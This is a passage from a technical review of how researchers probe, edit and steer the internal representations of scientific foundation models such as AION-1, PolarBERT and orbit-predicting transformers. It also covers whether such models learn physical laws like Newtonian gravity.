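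The model depends strongly on an input that doesn't improve its answers, possibly because it never received a complete image during training. A full image has more than twice as many tokens as the model received at a time, and a coarse map of the source could fill in what the missing patches would have shown. Kendiukhov did not test this explanation.

Withholding the catalogue brightness values as well would reduce accuracy, because correct values in the other filters halve the error, from 0.067 to 0.034 magnitudes. A user could instead run the model with and without the catalogue values and inspect any galaxy where the two predictions differ by much more than 0.067 magnitudes.

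These measurements come from one family of models and mostly from bright, relatively nearby galaxies in the Legacy Surveys. Map failures may be more or less common in deeper or more crowded images. Kendiukhov chose incorrect catalogue values to test the model's response, not to match the errors in real catalogues. AION-1 is the only public astronomical foundation model that takes an object map as input, so nobody can yet repeat the map test on another model. Researchers can still repeat the catalogue test on other models that combine raw data with catalogue products.

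## Changing representations to find what a prediction uses

Editing the input shows which data a prediction depends on, but not what information the network extracted from those data. For example, moving AION-1's object map lowers the model's brightness estimate, but this doesn't show how the network represents the presence of a source. Internal interventions address this by changing the representation at one layer and running the rest of the model to see how the prediction changes.

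### Four ways to change a representation

Sparse autoencoders are convenient for this work because they rewrite a representation as a baseline $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus a sum of feature directions $f_j$, each multiplied by its activation $z_j$. To remove a set $G$ of features, the researcher sets their activations to zero and adds up the rest:

$$h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j\notin G} z_j f_j.$$

To replace them instead, the researcher inserts the activations from another object, the donor:

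$$h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j\notin G} z_j f_j + \sum_{j\in G} z_j^{\text{donor}} f_j.$$

Rescaling multiplies a feature's activation by a chosen factor, $z_j \to s\,z_j$, so $s=0$ removes the feature and $s=1$ leaves it unchanged. To add a direction, the researcher picks a vector $v$ and a size $\alpha$ and computes $h' = h + \alpha v$, which doesn't require a dictionary.

| Change | What an effect beyond the controls shows | What a null result shows |
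|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature | The prediction depends on the feature, or the removal damaged the representation | The prediction does not need this feature on its own |
| Replace it with a donor's value | A realistic change in the feature is enough to change the prediction | The prediction does not respond to the feature while the others stay as they were |
| Rescale it | The shape of the response shows whether the prediction follows the feature's strength | The prediction is insensitive over the range tested |
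| Add a direction | The direction can steer the prediction, even if the model does not normally use it | The direction cannot steer the prediction from this layer at this size |

Setting a feature to zero can disrupt the model, as an unrealistic edit to the input can, because the feature may rarely be zero, or never be zero alongside the object's other features. A value taken from a donor is at least realistic, although its combination with the other features may not be. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and resampling their values gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

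Redundancy causes the opposite error, a null result when testers remove information that the model uses. Suppose a head returns the larger of two activations, and both equal 3. Removing either one leaves the output at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testers should therefore remove groups of related features as well as single ones.

The choice of layer matters because later layers can sometimes recover removed information from other representations. In PolarBERT, the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the second-layer feature for an event's depth in the detector, and the error of the predicted direction changed by only 0.006°. This does not show that the model ignores depth, because it also keeps a separate representation of each light pulse, which includes the sensor's position, and later layers could recover the depth from those. A change at the final layer avoids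 this problem because the heads use only the event summary.

### One feature and two heads

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on the final summary, with two heads. The direction head predicts where the neutrino came from. The uncertainty head, a small network that they trained afterwards with the rest of the model frozen, predicts how wrong that direction will be. If $\Delta\psi$ is the angle between the predicted and true directions, its target is

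$$\log(1 + \Delta\psi/1^\circ).$$

They fixed the thresholds in advance and compared each removal with 20 controls, in which they removed features active in a similar share of events. These controls also went through the dictionary, whose imperfect reconstruction moves the predicted direction by 0.65° on average even when no features are removed.

Removing the bright-clean feature, which responds to bright events with little noise, raised the direction head's average error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for removing control features. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average over many events moved the predicted direction by 56°.

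The comparison with 56° exaggerates the contrast, because that figure measures how far the prediction moved and the other two measure how much its error changed. Predictions can move without changing the average error much, since some move towards the true direction and others away from it. If a prediction with error $\psi$ moves by a small angle $\delta$ in a random direction, its expected error rises by about $\tfrac14\delta^2\cot\psi$, with angles in radians. For errors near 20°, a rise of 0.034° could therefore come from a movement of about 1.7°. That is about a thirtieth of 56°, so the conclusion that this head hardly uses the feature still holds.

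The same removal raised the uncertainty head's predicted log error by 0.31. This multiplies $1 + \Delta\psi/1^\circ$ by 1.36, so a predicted error of 10° becomes 14°. Replacing the whole summary with its average shifted the predicted log error by 0.85.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that weaken as events get noisier | −0.02° | +0.78 |
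| Feature for noise-dominated events | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 135 features that strengthen as events get noisier | −0.01° | −0.09 |

The group removals make redundancy an unlikely explanation for the direction head's null results. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tried ten replacements, such as writing clean events' activations into noisy events, and none changed the direction error more than its controls did.

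They repeated the removals with all four of their dictionaries. In all four, removing the bright-clean feature had no meaningful effect on the direction head but a clear effect on the uncertainty head, ranging from 0.19 to 0.61. The result for the group of 194 held except in one dictionary, where the corresponding group contained a feature that was essential for reconstructing the summary, and removing the group changed the direction output by about 10°. The effect of removing the single feature for noise-dominated events passed the threshold in only one of the three dictionaries that had such a feature.

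Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that whether a feature in the representation is used depends on the particular head, not on the feature alone. The experiment supports this well, because both heads received the same altered summary. An estimate of reconstruction error would be expected to depend on an event's brightness and noise, so the uncertainty head is a useful positive control. It shows that the removal was strong enough to affect a head that relies on this information.

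The null result applies only to the direction head, not to PolarBERT as a whole. A linear probe on the final summary predicts the direction with a mean error of 61.0°, close to the head's 59.0°, so the network has mostly worked out the direction by the time it produces that summary. It may have used signs of noise earlier, for example to discount unreliable pulses, and removing a feature from the final summary cannot undo that.

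Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained two more dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output instead of the summary. Removing any of 16 features in one, or 11 in the other, changed the predicted direction, so the head uses these features. None of them passed the tests for a known physical quantity.

The team also calculated how strongly the head responds to small changes along each direction in the summary. One direction accounts for 98% of the sensitivity summed over all events but none of the median event's sensitivity, because a minority of highly sensitive events dominates the total. For the uncertainty head, the leading direction accounts for 78% of the total and 77% of the median event's sensitivity, so the total represents a typical event fairly well.

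Further training can also make a quantity harder to recover from the summary if no current head needs it. A probe predicted an event's total charge from PolarBERT's summary with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before the network was adapted to predict directions, and 0.960 afterwards. The loss is small, but a probe result from the original network may not hold for an adapted version.

### A feature whose removal does damage

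Feature 973, which follows total charge only on average and failed the earlier tests, had a large effect on the direction head. Setting it to zero raised the direction error by 15.0° for bright, clean events and by 10.9° for dim, clean ones.

Rescaling the feature's activation either up or down from its natural value increased the error, giving a V-shaped curve. All four dictionaries contained a feature with this behaviour. If the head treated a higher activation as a sign of a brighter and therefore easier event, strengthening the feature might have reduced the error. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues interpret the feature as support for a well-formed representation, with no simple physical meaning.

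The V shape alone doesn't show that the feature lacks a clean meaning. A feature that encoded the neutrino's height above the horizon would probably give the same curve, because raising or lowering it would move an accurate prediction away from the truth. The feature's failure in the matched tests is better evidence. Plotting the predicted direction against the activation would be more informative than plotting the error. If the direction moved steadily upwards as the activation rose, the feature would be carrying information about height.

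The uncertainty head's output does change steadily with this feature. In one of the four dictionaries, two features shared the role, and the output changed steadily only when the team rescaled both together.

### Selecting well-measured neutrinos

Astronomers often prefer a smaller sample of well-measured events, and the uncertainty head can help them select one. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ranked held-out events by predicted error, kept those with the lowest values, and measured their median true error.

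| Selection | Median error, best 20% kept | Median error, best 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total charge | 20.2° | 37.7° |
| Lowest predicted error | 3.2° | 11.2° |

Without any selection, the median error was 51.3°. Total charge was the best single detector measurement at 20% efficiency (keeping 20% of events).

Little of this improvement can be credited to the named features. A linear model trained on the full summary did equally well, at 3.2°, and the bright-clean feature ranks events poorly by itself because it is active in only about 14% of them. The comparison with a single measurement also exaggerates the new head's advantage. In separating the best-measured quarter of events from the worst, a classifier using five event properties (four detector measurements and the zenith angle) reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the uncertainty head. The summary clearly contains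 more information than those five properties, but a selection based on all five would have been a fairer baseline than the single measurement's 20.2°.

The interventions show that the predicted error depends partly on recognisable signs of a good event, which helps explain why the ranking works. This evidence matters for real neutrinos because nobody knows their true directions. Users would still need to recalibrate the predicted errors, which were too small for events of intermediate difficulty even in the simulation.

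### Restoring a prediction by adding a direction

Kendiukhov used the fourth kind of change to test whether AION-1 represents the presence of a source along a single direction. The experiment starts from the collapse in estimated brightness that occurs when the object map moves away from the galaxy. Kendiukhov averaged the representations of 256 galaxies at the sixth of the encoder's twelve blocks, with the correct map and with the moved map, and took the difference:

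$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{h}_{\text{moved}}.$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the representation of a galaxy with a moved map should restore its brightness estimate $\hat y$ if this direction carries the relevant information. The score is the recovered share of the loss,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\hat y_{\alpha} - \hat y_{\text{moved}}}{\hat y_{\text{correct}} - \hat y_{\text{moved}}}.$$

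| Size of change | Difference of means | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 4$ | 46% | 5% |
| $\alpha = 8$ | 89% | 66% |

At $\alpha = 4$, the difference of means recovers 41 percentage points more than the random vector. Doubling the change makes the measured recovery much higher but shrinks the advantage over the random vector to 23 points. A very large change pushes the representation far outside its usual range, which in this model tends to raise the brightness estimate whatever the direction of the change. The score only measures whether the estimate went back up, so both a repair and a general disturbance can raise it. Kendiukhov chose $\alpha = 4$ before the experiment and reports the result for that value. A stricter test would also check whether the galaxy's estimated size and redshift return to their correct values.

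A single direction is only part of the explanation. The difference vectors of individual galaxies are similar but not identical, and it takes another 22 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation that the average direction leaves out. The experiment also does not show where AION-1 computes whether a source is present, because Kendiukhov changed only one block.

A sparse dictionary might isolate the relevant information more precisely than a difference of means, which includes everything that differs between the two conditions. Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries with 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 features, of which 16, 32 or 64 were active at a time. He combined the features in each dictionary that responded most strongly to a correct map into one vector, then scaled it to the same length as the difference of means. The results come from a separate set-up, so the percentages are not comparable with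 those above.

| Source of the added vector | Recovery at $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 13% |
| Sparse dictionaries (15) | 26–75%, median 52% |
| Difference of means | 64% |
| Principal components | 68–73% |

Every dictionary did better than the random vector, but thirteen of the fifteen did worse than the difference of means, which requires only a subtraction. Only one dictionary did better than principal components with the same number of active terms.

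The random seed made a large difference. Three dictionaries with 2,048 features, identical except for their seeds, recovered 63%, 64% and 46%. Dictionary size also seems to matter, though not in a simple way. With 32 features active, the three dictionaries with 8,192 features recovered 26–34%, while the three largest recovered 52–70%.

Reconstruction quality, the usual criterion for choosing a dictionary, did not identify the useful ones. The dictionary that reconstructed best left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 54% of the brightness. The one that recovered brightness best left 6.7% of the variance unexplained, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active.

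The spread between seeds justifies Kendiukhov's conclusion that testing a single dictionary reveals little about dictionaries in general. The evidence against dictionaries as such is weaker, because Kendiukhov selected features by how much their activation differed between the correct and moved maps, not by how much they affected the output. A different selection rule might have worked better. The effects found with PolarBERT's dictionaries also varied threefold in size, but their sign and the conclusion about the bright-clean feature stayed the same.

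### Rival mechanisms that pass the same interventions

An intervention can show that a head depends on a feature without showing how the network computes its answer. To test a claim about the computation, researchers propose a simple algorithm and match its intermediate variables to parts of the network's representation. They run the network on two inputs, copy one of those parts from the second run into the first, and do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm always give the same output after these swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

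More than one algorithm can pass this kind of test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team tested two algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate steps. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to place their steps within the network.

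They also worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each part's neurons as logic gates. In a larger experiment, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of such explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

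These counts overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups all the subnetworks that share an interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found subnetworks with different structures but interchangeable functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, suggesting that much of the variety is redundancy. But grouping doesn't resolve the XOR example, where two different algorithms passed.

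The problem is worse if researchers may rewrite the representation in any coordinates before matching it to an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the rewriting, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still produce every possible output. An unrestricted rewriting can then identify the input from the representation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and choose a representation that gives the required output, so a match doesn't show that the network computes that variable.

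This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear rewriting, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models cannot do the task. But the match failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit the rewriting.

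Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its significance. They argue that even a contrived match gives real control over the network, so it is reasonable to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation must also predict behaviour on inputs that researchers haven't yet tried. The failure on new names supports their position, because it shows that testing new inputs can distinguish a match that describes the network from one that was fitted to the test.

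Restricting the rewriting to linear functions is the usual safeguard, but it is not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear rewriting can join a direction that merely carries information to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The earlier abundance example gives a simple case. Let a representation contain a star's abundance $a$ and metallicity $m$ as two separate numbers, and let the head return $0.9m$, so that it ignores $a$ completely. A researcher rewrites the pair as

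$$u = \frac{a+m}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w = \frac{m-a}{\sqrt2},$$

and replaces $u$ with the value from a donor star while keeping $w$. Converting back gives a new metallicity of

$$m' = \frac{u_{\text{donor}} + w}{\sqrt2} = m + \frac{(a_{\text{donor}} - a) + (m_{\text{donor}} - m)}{2}.$$

If the donor has the same metallicity but an abundance 0.5 higher, $m'$ rises by 0.25 and the head's output by about 0.23. The output changes because the intervention transfers information from $a$, which the head doesn't use, to a number it does use. Replacing $a$ alone would leave the output unchanged, so it would be wrong to conclude from the intervention that the head uses the abundance.

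Sutter and colleagues found such features in trained language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. In an earlier debate about a related case, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still allows prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues point out that whether such an explanation is adequate depends on its purpose. Control is enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but an astronomer who wants to know whether a head measures an abundance needs to rule out this kind of false connection.

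One way to do so is to split the replaced direction into the part that changes the output and the part that doesn't. In the example, only $m$ changes the output, and among stars of equal metallicity $m$ carries no information about the abundance. The split is easy for a linear head and harder when many layers follow. This error is less likely with PolarBERT's dictionaries than with a rewriting trained to produce the right outputs, because the main dictionaries were trained only to reconstruct the summary, which didn't reward joining an unused direction to a useful one.

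Claims about the order of a computation remain the hardest to support. The suggested sequence for the iron network is hydrogen, then magnesium, then iron, but a network that combined all three signals in one step could respond to the same edits in the same way. To tell which is right, researchers need stars or interventions for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

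## Testing whether a model applies a physical law to new tasks

Researchers use probes and interventions to examine how a network performs a task it has already learned. But scientists value a physical law largely because they can also use it to answer questions nobody had in mind when it was discovered. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of planetary orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits and also gives the force on a planet, the path of a passing comet and the height of the tides. To support the claim that a model extends a law to new tasks, a tester has to study how it learns a new task from a few examples.

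*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the inductive bias probe to test this. A model's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to fit when several match the data. Many functions match any small dataset, so the ones a pretrained model fits depend heavily on its pretraining and design. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to fit functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses.

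### Scoring how a model extrapolates

The tester first postulates a world model, meaning a set of underlying states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to one of them. In the board game Othello, for example, $x$ could be a list of moves and $\phi(x)$ the resulting board. The test then has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$, with a different function $g$ for each dataset.
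2. Adapt a fresh copy of the pretrained model to each dataset $D$, which gives a predictor $\hat m_D$.
3. Give all the predictors the same held-out inputs, and compare their answers for pairs of inputs.

The test does not score accuracy. A small dataset may contain no label for a held-out input's state, and then no answer is wrong. For yes-or-no outputs, Vafa and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\} \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

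$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\} \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB (respecting state) is the share of same-state pairs to which the model gives the same answer. D-IB (distinguishing states) is the share of different-state pairs to which it gives different answers. Both are averages over all the datasets.

As a small example, take a counter that starts at position 1 on a line and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and SRR both end at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions with 0 or 1, and so four possible datasets. Suppose the adapted copies give these answers:

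| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR | SRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four rows contains two same-state pairs. Six of these eight pairs agree, so R-IB is 0.75. Each row also contains four different-state pairs. Four of these 16 pairs differ, so D-IB is 0.25.

A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because half of the datasets give both positions the same label. A learner that always answers 0 would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. A learner that flips a coin for every input would score 0.5 on both. Its D-IB would match the perfect learner's, so D-IB is of little use without R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect on both.

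### Continuous states and the oracle

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so two inputs almost never have exactly the same state. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the predictions for two inputs are, averaged over the datasets:

$$\hat I(x,x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

This is called extrapolative predictability. It should be close to zero for inputs with similar states and strongly negative for inputs with very different states.

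To calibrate it, they compute the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that learns from the same datasets but receives the true state instead of the raw input. Suppose each dataset's output is $w\cdot s$, where $s$ is the state and the components of $w$ vary independently between datasets with mean zero and variance one. An oracle that learns every function exactly then has

$$I^*(x,x') = -\lVert s-s'\rVert^2,$$

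the negative squared distance between the two states. The tester groups pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and plots the model's average value for each group. If the model extrapolates from the state as the oracle does, the points lie on the diagonal.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, which gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

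The inductive bias probe used 100 datasets, each with 100 labelled points. The labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of six numbers: the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses. The adapted copies of the model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

The team then tested the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

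$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass and $r$ the distance between them. They adapted the transformer to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also adapted it to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two labelled points from each test system.

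Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to see what rule these last predictions followed. The program builds candidate formulas from the variables and a few operations, varies and combines the better ones, and balances accuracy against length. The researchers ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
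|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2 r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

An oracle given the same task served as a control. It predicts each force by averaging the forces at the two training points with the most similar true states. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

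Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because all five samples come from one adapted network, which is a single function of its input. The formulas look like failed fits. No simulated planet has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the second formula is practically constant at 0.54. The third and fourth contain $1/m_1$, which is at least 1,000 in solar units, so their values jump almost at random from planet to planet. The experiment shows that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but provides little evidence of what they follow instead.

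The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the planet's mass directly, whereas the transformer could at best have inferred it from a few force labels. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because the period of an orbit of a given size depends only on the sum of the two masses, and Vafa and colleagues treat the star's movement as negligible.

Two of their other results are less open to this objection. For the solar system, they scaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and measured positions from the centre of mass, so the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses. The inductive bias was about as poor as before, and symbolic regression gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$. Missing information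 may explain some of the failure, but not all of it.

### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of the test on Othello and on the counter described above, which they call a lattice. They compared networks pretrained to predict the next move with networks of the same design that adapted to the small datasets from random weights. The table shows the rescaled scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that updates an internal memory at each step.

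| Network | Lattice with 5 positions: R-IB | D-IB | Othello: R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained networks' top predictions were always legal on the lattice and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello, but their scores were well short of 1. In Othello, the pretrained transformer was no better than the untrained one at respecting state and was worse at distinguishing it.

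One reason is that pretraining rewards a network for predicting legal moves, and different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards allowed the same moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five network designs showed the same pattern in both games. When the team adapted networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards.

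The scores are less reliable for predicting performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues adapted the networks to three further Othello tasks, such as predicting which colour has more pieces, and report that networks with better scores transferred better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with performance without their signs. The correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the published tables, have the same sizes to within rounding (about 0.5, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse.

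The ratio is a poor summary because random guessing makes D-IB nearly perfect. An untrained recurrent network scored 0.23 on R-IB and 0.99 on D-IB, which gives a ratio of about 23, while the other nine networks all had ratios below 5. R-IB alone has a correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy on the piece-counting task. It still misses some of the benefit of pretraining, since it was almost the same for the two Othello transformers even though pretraining raised accuracy on that task from 75% to 96%.

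### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer failed because of its design, and they begin with its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins represent neighbouring places. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the bins' vectors recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. The coordinates span 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the typical error is about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

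Liu and colleagues studied this problem with a simpler dataset of one-dimensional waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error of the learned map followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors accumulate when the network forecasts from its own predictions. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

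Accurate forecasts still did not guarantee a Newtonian representation. The representation depended on the context length, the number of past positions that the network receives. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes at many points in the network and reported the best $R^2$.

| Context | Force | Ellipse parameters | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
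| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. They say the Keplerian network fits an ellipse to the whole history and continues along it. This method forecasts better because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The Keplerian network has still learned real physics. An elliptical orbit with the star at one focus follows from the inverse-square law, and one of the quantities Liu and colleagues probed, the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, stays constant only under such a force. Kepler's laws hold for any planet around any star, so they are not a population correlation like the one between metallicity and alpha elements. But they cover fewer situations than Newton's law. For example, an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions does not predict how its path will change when a massive body passes close by.

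### A readable force and a usable force

The result for the two-position context is weaker evidence of a Newtonian mechanism than it looks. For positions $\mathbf r_t$ at intervals $\Delta t$, the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$ is approximately

$$\mathbf a_t \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{t+1}-2\mathbf r_t+\mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Each component of the force is a linear combination of the next position and the two positions that the network receives, so a probe can read the components from any layer that contains all three positions in linear form, however the network computed its prediction. The strength of the force is not a linear combination of its components, so the high $R^2$ for strength is more informative. An untrained network would be a useful baseline for that result, as it was for galaxy images.

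Liu and colleagues also simplified the physics. All their planets orbit the same star, so the acceleration depends only on position, and two positions are enough to predict the next. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies by a factor of ten. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so a network needs at least three. The two-position network therefore shows that a transformer can represent one star's gravitational field, but not that it can represent how gravity depends on mass.

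The two teams also apply different criteria. Liu and colleagues test whether a probe can read the force from the network, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network uses Newtonian state when it learns a new task. A network may not use a quantity that a probe can read from it, as the earlier probe experiments showed. Liu and colleagues did not adapt their networks to new tasks, so they have not shown that the repaired networks would pass the inductive bias probe.

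Success with a differently designed network doesn't contradict what Vafa and colleagues claim about the original one. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether foundation models have moved from prediction to world models so far, not whether they could.

### Whether the adaptation caused the failure

A network might represent the force and then lose it during fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned all 109 million parameters, which can overwrite what the network learned before. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment to test this. It measured how well the predicted force correlated with the true force on 50 test sets whose physical parameters lay outside the training range.

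| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 |

They conclude that the network had learned the force and that full fine-tuning erased that knowledge. They attribute the loss to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. After fine-tuning, individual neurons tracked speed and distance less closely but tracked mass as well as before.

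The comparison varied both the adaptation method and the training data. According to the settings Internò and colleagues list, the frozen probe learned from 10,000 trajectories from the varied pretraining data, while the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow data. The difference in labels could account for much of the gap. The erasure was also partial, since the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15. The single star mass can't explain every failure that Vafa and colleagues found, because they describe sampling many star masses for the force-strength experiment.

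Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to the frozen probe's output. Their best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a residual term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square part omits both masses, but the true force is proportional to their product. A shorter candidate, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, increases with distance, whereas gravity weakens. The probe's predictions follow the true force fairly closely, but the formula only roughly matches Newton's law.

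Full fine-tuning can also hide a network's failure to learn physics during pretraining. A network trained to predict the next state of a simulated supernova did so poorly, and a linear probe on the frozen network estimated the internal energy with a typical error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced this error to 18%. Internò and colleagues argue that the network learned the energy from the new labels rather than from pretraining. Zhao and Ting likewise consider training a small head on a frozen network the cleaner test of transferable physics in astronomy, where labels are scarce.

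A linear readout from a frozen model does not always recover the force, however. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained token-based transformers on 100,000 two-body systems. Linear readouts of acceleration from four of their frozen models had normalised errors of about 0.99, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. These models were trained on a hundredth as many trajectories as the original model. The measure is also harsh, because a few close orbits can dominate the error when orbit sizes differ by a factor of 100 and accelerations by a factor of more than 10,000.

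The same study shows that a model's forecasts can improve without the model getting better at learning forces. When Christou and colleagues also trained a model to predict angular momentum, its mean forecast error over five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units. They then adapted the models with and without this extra training to predict forces. Both scored 0.29 for the direction of the predicted forces, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means no alignment on average.

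A model can be tested without changing its parameters by giving it examples in its input. Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 an orbit and ten force values, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most predictions were poor. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models now exist, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

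### An experiment to separate the explanations

The network may never have represented the force, full fine-tuning may have erased it, or the network may rely on ellipses. An experiment to decide between these explanations would use orbits around stars of different masses, because if all the stars had the same mass, the force would depend on position alone. It would compare networks that receive tokens with networks that receive continuous coordinates, and contexts of three positions with contexts of 100. Each network would learn the force from the same labels in two ways, through a linear head on the frozen network and through full fine-tuning. Adapting untrained networks in the same ways would show how much the adaptation achieves without pretraining.

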